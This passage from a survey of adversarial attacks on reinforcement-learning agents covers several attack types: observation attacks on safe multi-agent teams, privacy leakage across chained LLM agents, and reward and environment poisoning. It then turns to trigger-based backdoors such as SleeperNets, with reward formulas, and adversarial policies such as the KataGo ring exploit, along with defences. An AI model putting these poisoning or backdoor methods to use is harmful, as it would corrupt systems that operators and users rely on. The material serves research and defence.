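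The table shows results for a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, trained with four different algorithms. MinMax-C altered the observations of three agents, with ε = 0.06:

| Training algorithm | Reward: normal | Reward: attacked | Safety cost: normal | Safety cost: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
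| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

The reward rose slightly in every case, while the safety cost rose by about 20 points or more. Someone who monitored only the reward would have seen a small improvement. The designer could subtract the safety cost from the reward to get a single score, but that score would depend on how heavily safety cost was weighted. For MAPPO-Lag, the attack would still look like an improvement if each point of safety cost counted for less than 0.37 points of reward.

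A second version, MinMax-R, instead uses estimates of future reward to push the affected agents towards actions that should earn more. This also raised the safety cost, and on a simulated running task it raised it more than any other attack tested. This is probably because the team had learned to give up some reward to stay safe, and the attack undid that restraint. An attacker may therefore be able to make a team dangerous without knowing its safety rules.

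The evidence that MinMax improves on earlier attacks is weaker. On MAPPO-Lag, an older attack that also targets safety cost produced a cost of 18.6, compared with 21.4 for MinMax-C, and both results varied by more than 9 points. On MACPO, random noise raised the cost to 128.8, almost as much as MinMax-C. The noise also lowered the reward by about 5 per cent, but normal variation might have hidden even that drop.

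Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost from attacking a single step. The limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of affected agents, so going from one agent to three multiplies it by nine. The measured extra cost grew much more slowly. On MACPO, it was 40.4 with one affected agent, 60.3 with two and 63.7 with three. Larger changes to the observations didn't always do more damage.

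With two affected agents, the attack took about 0.6 seconds to compute each step, which would be too slow for many moving robots. The paper recommends that defenders compare the predicted safety cost with the observed one and watch both alongside the reward.

### Integrity, availability and privacy

Researchers disagree about how attacks on agents fit the older categories of integrity, availability and privacy. Demontis and colleagues classify attacks during deployment that lower the agent's return or drive it to a chosen state as integrity violations, and attacks during training that install a target policy as availability violations. Behzadan and Munir classify making an agent learn the wrong policy as an integrity violation. Nodari describes degrading an agent's performance as denial of service, which is an attack on availability.

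It is clearer to classify an attack by its result, because the same goal can lead to different harms:

| Goal | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the return | The agent pays the wrong amounts | It pays nothing for a week | – |
| Force an action | It approves a forged invoice | It locks its own account | It emails a contract to a stranger |
| Reach a state | The database contains a false account | The payment queue is full | A private file is on a public server |
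| Install a policy | It favours one supplier | It rejects every invoice | It copies every email to the attacker |
| Maximise the attacker's reward | The attacker is paid twice | A rival's invoices wait | The attacker learns a rival's prices |

The scheme that Demontis and colleagues use has no separate category for the attacker's own reward, so they list the colluding cars under reaching a target state. It also leaves out availability attacks during deployment. But slowing an agent down can make it less available even if it eventually succeeds, and the delay may not show up in its return. In the food-collection tasks, Andam and colleagues found that Misalign made episodes up to 285.8 per cent longer with the largest changes they tried. With ε = 0.25, the increase ranged from 4 to 189 per cent, and with smaller changes some episodes became shorter.

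Privacy attacks can also supply the knowledge for other attacks. Demontis and colleagues found only one study of stealing a reinforcement-learning agent's policy. In that study, the attacker inferred the type of training algorithm from the victim's actions and then trained an imitation, which can serve as a surrogate for the victim in other attacks.

### Privacy loss along a chain of agents

When several agents handle a request in turn, each may know something the others don't. One might know the company's spending limit, another might know which supplier it prefers, and a third might write the email to a supplier. A supplier who sees only that email may still be able to infer some of what the earlier agents knew.

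Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this leakage with mutual information, I(O; S), which is how much seeing the output O reduces uncertainty about the secret S. Their attacker sees only the final output. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ and passes its output Oᵢ to the next agent. If the secrets are independent of one another and each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, they prove that

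I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2ᴺ⁻ⁱ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a limit on leaked information, not on the size of a change. If every agent has the same limit ε, the total is at most 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. A leak from the first of five agents counts 16 times as much as one from the last.

The doubling at each step is probably too pessimistic. If the agents' other inputs contain no information about the secrets, an agent can reveal no more about earlier secrets than the previous agent's output contained. Each step then adds at most εᵢ to the total, so five agents leak at most 5ε. That can still be too much for a system whose designers checked each agent separately.

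In experiments on medical questions with the LLaMA-7B language model, the estimated average leakage was 0.49 with two agents, 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. Asif and Amiri see this as support for their theory, but the growth is closer to a straight line than to repeated doubling. The figures are also averages of the leakage in the agents' outputs, so they don't directly test the limit on what the final output reveals. Attempts to extract secrets failed 42 per cent of the time with two agents and 21 per cent of the time with five.

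Penalizing leakage during training raised these shares to 81 and 70 per cent. It also reduced success on ordinary questions from 95 to 89 per cent with two agents and from 87 to 81 per cent with five.

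## Attacks on agents that are still learning

A classifier usually learns from examples that someone has already collected. As Behzadan and Munir point out, supervised learning generally draws its training data from a fixed distribution, so corrupting one example leaves the others unchanged. But an agent that learns by trial and error collects its own data, so a corrupted step changes what it does next and therefore the data it learns from. For example, a delivery robot that receives a false penalty in a short corridor may then avoid the corridor and never record the good results that would correct the mistake.

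As with the chatbot Tay, this makes attacks on training and deployment hard to separate. A false camera image that makes a car brake is an attack at execution time, but if the car later learns from its record of that moment, the same image is also poisoning. How far the damage spreads depends on how the agent learns. Demontis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of method:

- On-policy methods update the policy from data that the same policy has just collected, so each corrupted update shapes the next batch of data.
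- Off-policy methods can reuse records from earlier policies, so the agent may learn from one corrupted record many times.
- Offline methods use a fixed data set and collect nothing new, so attacking them is much like poisoning a classifier.

### A choice between two options

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner collects its own data. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. There are no states to move between, so a choice affects later rounds only through what the learner finds out. A news site might use such a learner to decide which article to show, with clicks as rewards.

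*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each arm the learner chooses and its true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to settle on a worse arm.

Suppose arm A pays 0.7 and arm B pays 0.5, the same amount every time. The learner picks at random in the first ten rounds. After that, it picks at random with probability 10/t in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the higher average reward so far. Whenever it tries A, the attacker subtracts 0.21, so A appears to pay 0.49. The expected results are:

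| Rounds | Times the attacked learner tries A | Attacker's total change to rewards | Victim's loss under attack | Victim's loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39 | 8 | 1,992 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 62 | 13 | 199,988 | 12 |

The learner's loss is the shortfall in its reward compared with always choosing A. With 100 times as many rounds, the learner loses 100 times as much, but the total change the attacker makes to rewards grows by a factor of only 1.6. This is because the learner soon prefers B, whose rewards the attacker leaves alone, and the attacker intervenes only when the learner tries A. The learner tries A in round t with probability 5/t, and the sum of these probabilities over T rounds grows in proportion to log T.

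The same argument works against any learner whose regret grows no faster than log T. Regret is the learner's total shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm. Under attack, B is the best arm according to the rewards the learner receives, and each try of A adds 0.01 to its apparent regret. If that regret is at most C log T, the learner can try A at most 100 × C log T times. The attacker therefore needs to change the rewards only a little in total, because the same guarantee that helps the learner find the best arm limits how often it tries A.

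A learner that kept choosing at random in 10 per cent of rounds would try A 50,000 times in a million rounds, for a total attack cost of 10,500. But it would still choose B in 95 per cent of rounds and would lose some reward even without an attack.

The attacker could instead raise B's reward to 0.71, but would then pay every time the learner chose B, about 2,092 over 10,000 rounds.

When rewards vary from round to round, making A look only slightly worse than B increases the total amount by which the attacker must change rewards. UCB, a popular algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often, tries the worse of two arms a number of times roughly proportional to log T/ε², where T is the number of rounds and ε is the difference between the arms' average rewards. Widening the apparent difference from 0.01 to 0.2 increases the change made in each attack from 0.21 to 0.4, but divides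 the number of attacks by about 400.

An attacker also seldom knows the true averages. In the main attacks of Jun and colleagues, the attacker estimates them from the rewards seen so far and keeps A's apparent average below B's by a safety margin. The total change to the rewards still grows with log T. In one simulation, a learner like the one above chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, versus 6 without an attack. UCB chose it in all but two of 10 million rounds, versus 156 without an attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves a lower bound on the total change needed to attack UCB and gives an attack that nearly reaches it. It also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

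These attackers can alter every reward from A, which requires access to the site's own systems, and Jun and colleagues set no limit on how much they can change each one. Someone who can only send fake visitors has less power. If 70 per cent of real visitors shown A click on it, and 50 per cent of those shown B click on B, fake visitors who never click must make up more than 2/7 (about 29 per cent) of the visitors shown A to push its click rate below B's. A similar limit applies when developers fine-tune a language model using human ratings as rewards, because each rater controls only a share of the ratings.

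### Making a bad policy look optimal

In an MDP, a choice also affects later states and rewards, so the attacker has to make a whole policy look best. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write this requirement as

ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every policy π ≠ π†

Here π† is the attacker's target policy, M̂ is the poisoned environment, ρ is the average reward per step and ε is a safety margin. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the environment that meets the requirement. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,023 deterministic policies besides the target, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the ten that differ from it in a single state.

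The attacker can change the rewards or the transition probabilities. The car at the junction illustrates both, with its discounted return in place of ρ. Braking is worth 8 and driving on is worth −10.8. To make driving on look better by a margin of 1, an attacker could:

- lower the reward for braking by 19.8;
- replace the reward of −100 for a collision with 10;
- arrange for another vehicle to hit the car one time in five when it brakes.

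The first and third methods require the attacker to intervene only when the car brakes, which becomes rare as the car learns to drive on. The second requires an intervention of size 110 at every collision, and a car that always drives on collides on one in five approaches, so the attacker has to keep intervening.

Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target actions' rewards and transitions unchanged when they attack a learner that is exploring its environment. In their simulations, the average size of the attacker's changes per step fell towards zero, while without this restriction their total size grew in proportion to time. The restriction doesn't help against a victim that plans once, from a description of the environment that the attacker has already altered, and it can force the attacker to make much larger changes.

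An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always make the target policy look best, but one who can change only transitions sometimes can't. For example, if every action in every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions can't make one policy better than another. The attacker must also know the original rewards and transitions, but not the victim's learning algorithm. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) extends the work to an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions.

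### How much an attacker must change, and how fast it works

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020; not the team that introduced the SA-MDP) limits the attacker to changing each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that state and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state.

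In the long run, the attacker can push these estimates at most Δ/(1 − γ) from their true values. The attack must therefore fail if

Δ < (1 − γ)g / 2

where g is the smallest gap, in any state, between the values of the best and second-best actions. The attack can succeed if

Δ > (1 + γ)h / 2

where h is the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative.

At the junction, g and h are both 18.8 and γ is 0.9, so the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.94 and can succeed if Δ is above 17.86. The actual threshold is about 4.95, because the attacker can lower both rewards that follow braking and raise both that follow driving on. The 0.94 limit is so cautious partly because it allows for false rewards that continue forever. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions are much better than the rest.

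The speed of the attack depends on whether the attacker responds to what the victim is learning. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the change for each state and action in advance, then waits for the victim to wander into the states that matter. In the worst case, the wait grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker reads the victim's current estimates and uses false rewards to guide it:

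1. Pick the target state farthest from the start.
2. Reward moves towards that state until the victim goes there.
3. Reward the target action in that state until the victim prefers it.
4. Repeat with the next-farthest target state, without disturbing what the victim has already learned.

If there are few target states, the time this takes grows only polynomially in environments such as grids.

Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on a row of five states, where the attacker wanted the agent to walk away from its goal and into a wall. Over 100,000 steps, the victim's policy differed from the one the attacker wanted for an average of 9,430 steps under the non-adaptive attack and 30 under the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker by up to 0.2, but raising the limit improved non-adaptive attacks only a little. When both could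 change rewards by at most 0.1, adapting brought no advantage. The adaptive attacker also needs to read the victim's estimates at every step, which few outsiders could do.

### Environments that resist poisoning

A learner that generalises from one action to another can be harder to mislead. Suppose a shop's learner assumes that profit is proportional to the discount it offers. The true profit is 0.4 at a 10 per cent discount and 0.8 at 20 per cent. An attacker wants the learner to settle on 10 per cent without having to falsify the results of that choice indefinitely. But the true results at 10 per cent imply a profit of 0.04 per percentage point, and therefore 0.8 at 20 per cent. Each time the learner chooses 10 per cent and sees the true profit, it gains evidence that 20 per cent is better.

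*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this effect in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The test searches for reward weights that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged but make those actions the best by a margin ε in every state the target policy visits. If the largest possible ε is positive, an attacker can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, a successful attack on at least one standard learner requires total tampering that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

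The team applied the test to learned linear models of three simulated control tasks. Attacks achieved their goal in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases that the test classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of those it classed as robust. But each result applies only to the learned model. Because training involves chance, the same task could be classed as vulnerable after one training run and robust after another.

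### Poisoning several learners at once

When several agents learn together, their algorithms search for an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An attacker therefore has to make the target policies the only equilibrium. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) consider attackers who can replace the agents' actions, change their rewards, or do both. As with bandits, the attacker can keep the total manipulation small only by not interfering when the agents follow the target policies.

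Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants a warehouse robot to wait at a doorway. Waiting gives the robot a reward of 0.1 per step, while going through the doorway leads to a loading bay, where it can get a reward of 1.

An attacker who can only replace actions needs to swap "go through" for something worse than waiting, which is impossible if waiting is already the robot's worst option. An attacker who can only change rewards can cut the reward for going through to 0, but the robot still reaches the loading bay and earns 1 there. A reward of −100 would deter it but would be easy to spot.

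The mixed attack makes the robot wait regardless of the action it chose, and sets its reward to 0 if it chose anything other than waiting. Choosing to go through therefore brings less reward than choosing to wait, and the robot ends up in the same place either way. Liu and Lai prove that in some games, neither changing actions alone nor changing rewards alone can succeed with little manipulation, even if the attacker knows everything about the game. For reward changes, the proof assumes that average rewards must stay within their normal range. The mixed attack only requires a target policy that always gives every agent a positive reward.

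The table gives their upper limits on the attacker's cost, which counts 1 for each replaced action plus the size of each change to a reward. There are m agents, and 𝓡(T) is an upper limit on each agent's regret over T steps:

| What the attacker knows | Attack | Limit on expected cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the game (white-box) | Actions only | 2m³𝓡(T)/Δₘᵢₙ | Some joint action is worse than the target for every agent |
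| Everything about the game (white-box) | Rewards only | m²𝓡(T)/η | The target's rewards are large compared with the spread of rewards over the remaining steps |
| The target policy (grey-box) | Both | 2m𝓡(T)/Rₘᵢₙ | The target always pays every agent |
| Only the attacker's own rewards (black-box) | Both | Grows as K^(2/3) over K episodes | As above, and the agents use an algorithm called V-learning |

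Δₘᵢₙ is the target's smallest advantage over the replacement action, η is the margin the attacker creates, and Rₘᵢₙ is the lowest average reward the target yields. The grey-box attacker knows much less than the white-box attackers, yet the upper bound on its attack cost grows more slowly with the number of agents because it can control both actions and rewards. The black-box attacker first has to find out which policy serves its interests, so it explores the game by overriding every agent's actions while giving them all a constant reward of 1.

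### Backdoors in agents

A victim with a backdoor can pass a first test that might expose one that has learned a bad policy. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines two goals for the attacker: the victim should take the attacker's chosen action whenever it observes the trigger, and otherwise earn as much reward as a cleanly trained agent.

TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, adds the trigger to some of the agent's observations during training. In those states it replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. The attack can fail when the later consequences of an action outweigh this reward. Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker at the junction and the target action is to drive on. With the sticker present, braking is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and driving on is worth 1 − 10.8 = −9.8, so the car learns to keep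 braking.

A larger fixed reward would work at this junction, but Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some environments no fixed reward works, however large. In other environments, the agent takes a slower route to collect the extra reward, which reveals the attack.

Their own attack, SleeperNets, cancels the consequences. In a state with the trigger, it sets the reward to

r′ = 1(a = a†) − γV(s′)

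where a† is the target action, and 1(a = a†) is 1 if the agent took that action and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the value of whatever comes next, so driving on is worth 1 and braking is worth 0. The attack also adjusts the reward of the previous step, so that the agent has no reason to seek or avoid states with the trigger.

In one attack, the attacker waits until the episode ends, uses the rewards the agent earned to estimate the value of the next state, V(s′), and edits the stored record before the agent learns from it. TrojDRL instead changes observations and rewards during the episode. Both attacks require access to the computer that trains the agent.

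Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and a later attack, BadRL, that couldn't alter the agent's actions. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action:

| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL version | BadRL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Robot car navigation | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
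| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

Agents with a SleeperNets backdoor earned at least 96.5 per cent of the normal return. In the highway task, poisoning 0.25 per cent of observations was enough for a success rate above 95 per cent. The attack stopped poisoning whenever the trigger's success rate reached 100 per cent, which lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001 per cent in Breakout and 0.0006 per cent in Bitcoin trading. The averages come from three training runs per attack, and the table shows each attack's best result from two reward settings.

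These success rates are for single actions, but an attacker may need a long run of target actions. If each action succeeded independently, a 57.2 per cent success rate would produce ten target actions in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time, and a 97.5 per cent rate would do so 78 per cent of the time.

In other backdoors, the trigger starts a longer run of behaviour. BACKDOORL, an attack on agents for competitive games, uses imitation learning to train the victim to switch to a different policy when it observes the trigger. The attacker needs complete control of the training process. Another attack targets agents with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step. Its effect continues after the trigger has disappeared, so an investigator may find nothing unusual in what the agent was observing when it took the harmful action.

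SleeperNets can leave evidence in the training records, because it has to change rewards by large amounts to cancel large consequences. If the car at the junction drives on and collides, the poisoned record shows a reward of 1 + 90 = 91 for driving on, although no genuine reward there exceeds 10. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who scans for such outliers may detect the attack, and recommend isolating the systems used to train agents.

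## Opponents that defeat an agent by ordinary moves

Poisoning requires access to a victim's rewards, actions or training records. An attacker with an adversarial policy needs no such access, because its ordinary moves already affect what the victim observes. For example, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data, and a driver can swerve in front of a self-driving car. The attacker is limited to such moves, so the trader can't alter anyone else's orders and the driver can't make a building vanish from the car's camera image.

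In a POSG, such an attacker is one of the agents, and its set of legal actions replaces the limit ε on the size of a change. The attacker can step into the road, which alters thousands of pixels at once, but may be unable to alter one chosen pixel slightly.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's guaranteed value is its average result against the opponent that does worst by it. The value of the game, v*, is the best guarantee that any policy can offer. Exploitability is the gap between the two:

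exploitability(π) = v* − min over σ of u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against an opponent who follows σ.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone. Suppose the victim picks rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each:

| Opponent | Victim wins | Victim loses | Victim's average result |
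|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each option equally often | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

An opponent who mixes the three options gets a weighted average of the last three rows, so constant paper is the worst case and the victim's exploitability is 0.1. A test against the uniform opponent would miss this, as would a test against a copy of the victim, since every policy breaks even against itself in a symmetric game. Constant paper beats the victim but is a far worse policy, with an exploitability of 1, because constant scissors defeats it every time.

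Nobody can check every opponent in a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but training an attacker gives a lower limit on an agent's exploitability. If the players draw colours at random, the value of Go is a 50 per cent chance of winning, so an attacker that wins 97 per cent of games shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack sets no upper limit, because a better attacker may exist.

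### Robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots in four games: a penalty shootout, two kinds of sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of the agents in training. One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, since each side gains by exploiting the other.

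The attacker could play against the victim without limit but couldn't inspect its network. Because the victim's policy stayed fixed, the attacker faced an MDP, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of observation attacks. Here, though, the attacker's actions were legal moves instead of false states. The attacker learned with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and received a reward only at the end of each episode. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

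In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing its observations of the blocker's position with fixed values:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
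| Adversarial policy | 86% | About 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the attacker. The runner was therefore failing because of what it saw the attacker do. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the failure, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling. A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88 per cent of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of matches against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. It did poorly with four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 instead of 24, but a four-legged body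 is also harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play normal opponents. When the runner trained against both, normal opponents won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. The retraining may have fixed the original confusion, but new attackers beat both retrained runners at least as often as before by tripping them.

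### A blind spot in Go programs

Standen and colleagues judged adversarial policies the least effective of the five attacks they compared. The results in Go are hard to reconcile with that ranking.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. They capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search per move in "visits".

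*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) assumes grey-box access, meaning that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. The attacker started from a random network and trained against frozen versions of KataGo, moving on to stronger versions as it improved. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

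The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then blocked KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a deeper weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is easy even for amateurs. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

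This "cyclic" attack won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already well beyond the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 36 of 50 games. More search lowers the attack's win rate, but far too slowly to be a practical defence.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not been trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against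 ELF OpenGo. The strategy therefore transfers better than the trained policy, and a person who understands the strategy needs no access to the victim's network.

### Three defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games in one test against KataGo at 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

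Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training and added two of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each defended program they trained new attackers:

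| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
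| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14 per cent.)

All the attackers in the table use rings, which differ in size and in the shape of the group inside. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that learned to defend against one often failed against the next. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

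The nine-round defence weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the retrained program lost 66 per cent of games to the version of KataGo from which it started. This ordinary strong opponent therefore beat it more often than the attacker did, although the attacker used less search and was otherwise a weak player. The defence did give some protection. An attacker trained separately from the nine rounds, with about 5 per cent of the victim's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

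The vision transformer has the weakness too, so it is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never need to learn about rings. The last row of the table is weak evidence of how much training an attack needs, since the transformer had a short training run and the attacker's total includes the original attacker's training.

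Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker won 23.91 per cent against the combined network, compared with 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional one. The combined network is clearly better at reading rings, but the researchers did not retrain the attacker against it, and retrained attackers broke the other defences.

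### Attack or ordinary competition?

Every Go player tries to win, and studying a rival's weaknesses is normal preparation, so these attackers could be seen as simply opponents. Wang and colleagues partly agree, and would hesitate to call it an attack if someone trained a better Go player than KataGo with less computation. They look instead for a cycle, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the attacker. In rock-paper-scissors, constant paper beats the 0.4–0.3–0.3 player, which beats constant scissors, which beats constant paper. In Go, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

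A cycle is good evidence that the attacker has found a specific weakness, but it isn't a reliable way to define an attack. A world champion who learned the ring trick would exploit the same weakness in KataGo without losing to the players KataGo beats. Tseng and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on the attacker's general ability. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over from it at well-chosen moments, would consistently turn its losses into wins. Every program they tested failed, since an amateur can capture the group inside the ring.

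Whether the word "attack" fits depends on the security claim. In a tournament, the ring trick is a legitimate way to win. If a bank relies on a claim that its trading program withstands hostile traders, heavy losses to legal orders refute that claim, even if no one calls the orders an attack. KataGo's average results did not reveal its weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone exploited them.

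### Opponents with interests of their own

In a zero-sum game, harming the victim and helping oneself are the same goal. Elsewhere an attacker has to weigh them, which can be written as

maximise V_att − λV_victim

where V_att and V_victim are the two players' expected returns and λ is how much the attacker cares about doing harm. Suppose another driver meets a self-driving car where two lanes merge:

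| Other driver's move | Own return | Victim's return | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut in | 3 | −4 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Crash into the car | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |

A selfish driver and a driver with λ = 1 both cut in, but once λ exceeds about 1.07, the driver's best move is to crash. Testing against a pure saboteur may therefore reveal only crashes and miss the cutting in that the car will meet every day.

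*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the designers of SAJA) sets λ = 1 for its attackers and assumes that they know the victim's rewards as well as their own. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players also earn rewards along the way, for example by collecting resources, so an attacker can score well without hurting the victim. An attacker that maximised only its own reward won 31 per cent of games, while one that maximised the difference between its reward and the victim's won 98 per cent. An attacker that only minimised the victim's reward never won or drew. Crippling an opponent in StarCraft takes an economy and an army, and that attacker had no direct incentive to build them.

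The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The paper's supplement reproduces a comment, apparently from a reviewer, that the earlier method of Gleave and colleagues was meant to minimise the victim's reward, so the 31 per cent attacker misrepresents it. The commenter adds that this goal would be unrealistic in many applications, since a car that pursued it would ignore its own safety.

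The sumo game with four-legged robots shows how much the exact rewards matter. A player receives 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss or a draw, so an attacker trained only on its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. Under the difference objective, a loss scores −2,000, but a draw scores 0 because both players receive −1,000. The rules also declare a draw if a player falls out of the ring without touching its opponent. The attacker learned to jump out, and avoided defeat in about 88 per cent of matches. Hiding the attacker from the victim made almost no difference, because the attacker was exploiting the rules and not the victim's perception.

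Exploitability is less informative in mixed settings. A driver who is willing to die can ram almost any car, so nearly every driving policy has the same low guaranteed value. Gleave and colleagues avoided such settings because even an optimal policy may be exploitable there. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) adds that agents trained in games with shared gains may learn to cooperate in ways that others can exploit. A car that always gives way prevents collisions, but impatient drivers can take advantage of it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that with more than two players, equilibrium policies lose the guarantees they offer in two-player zero-sum games.

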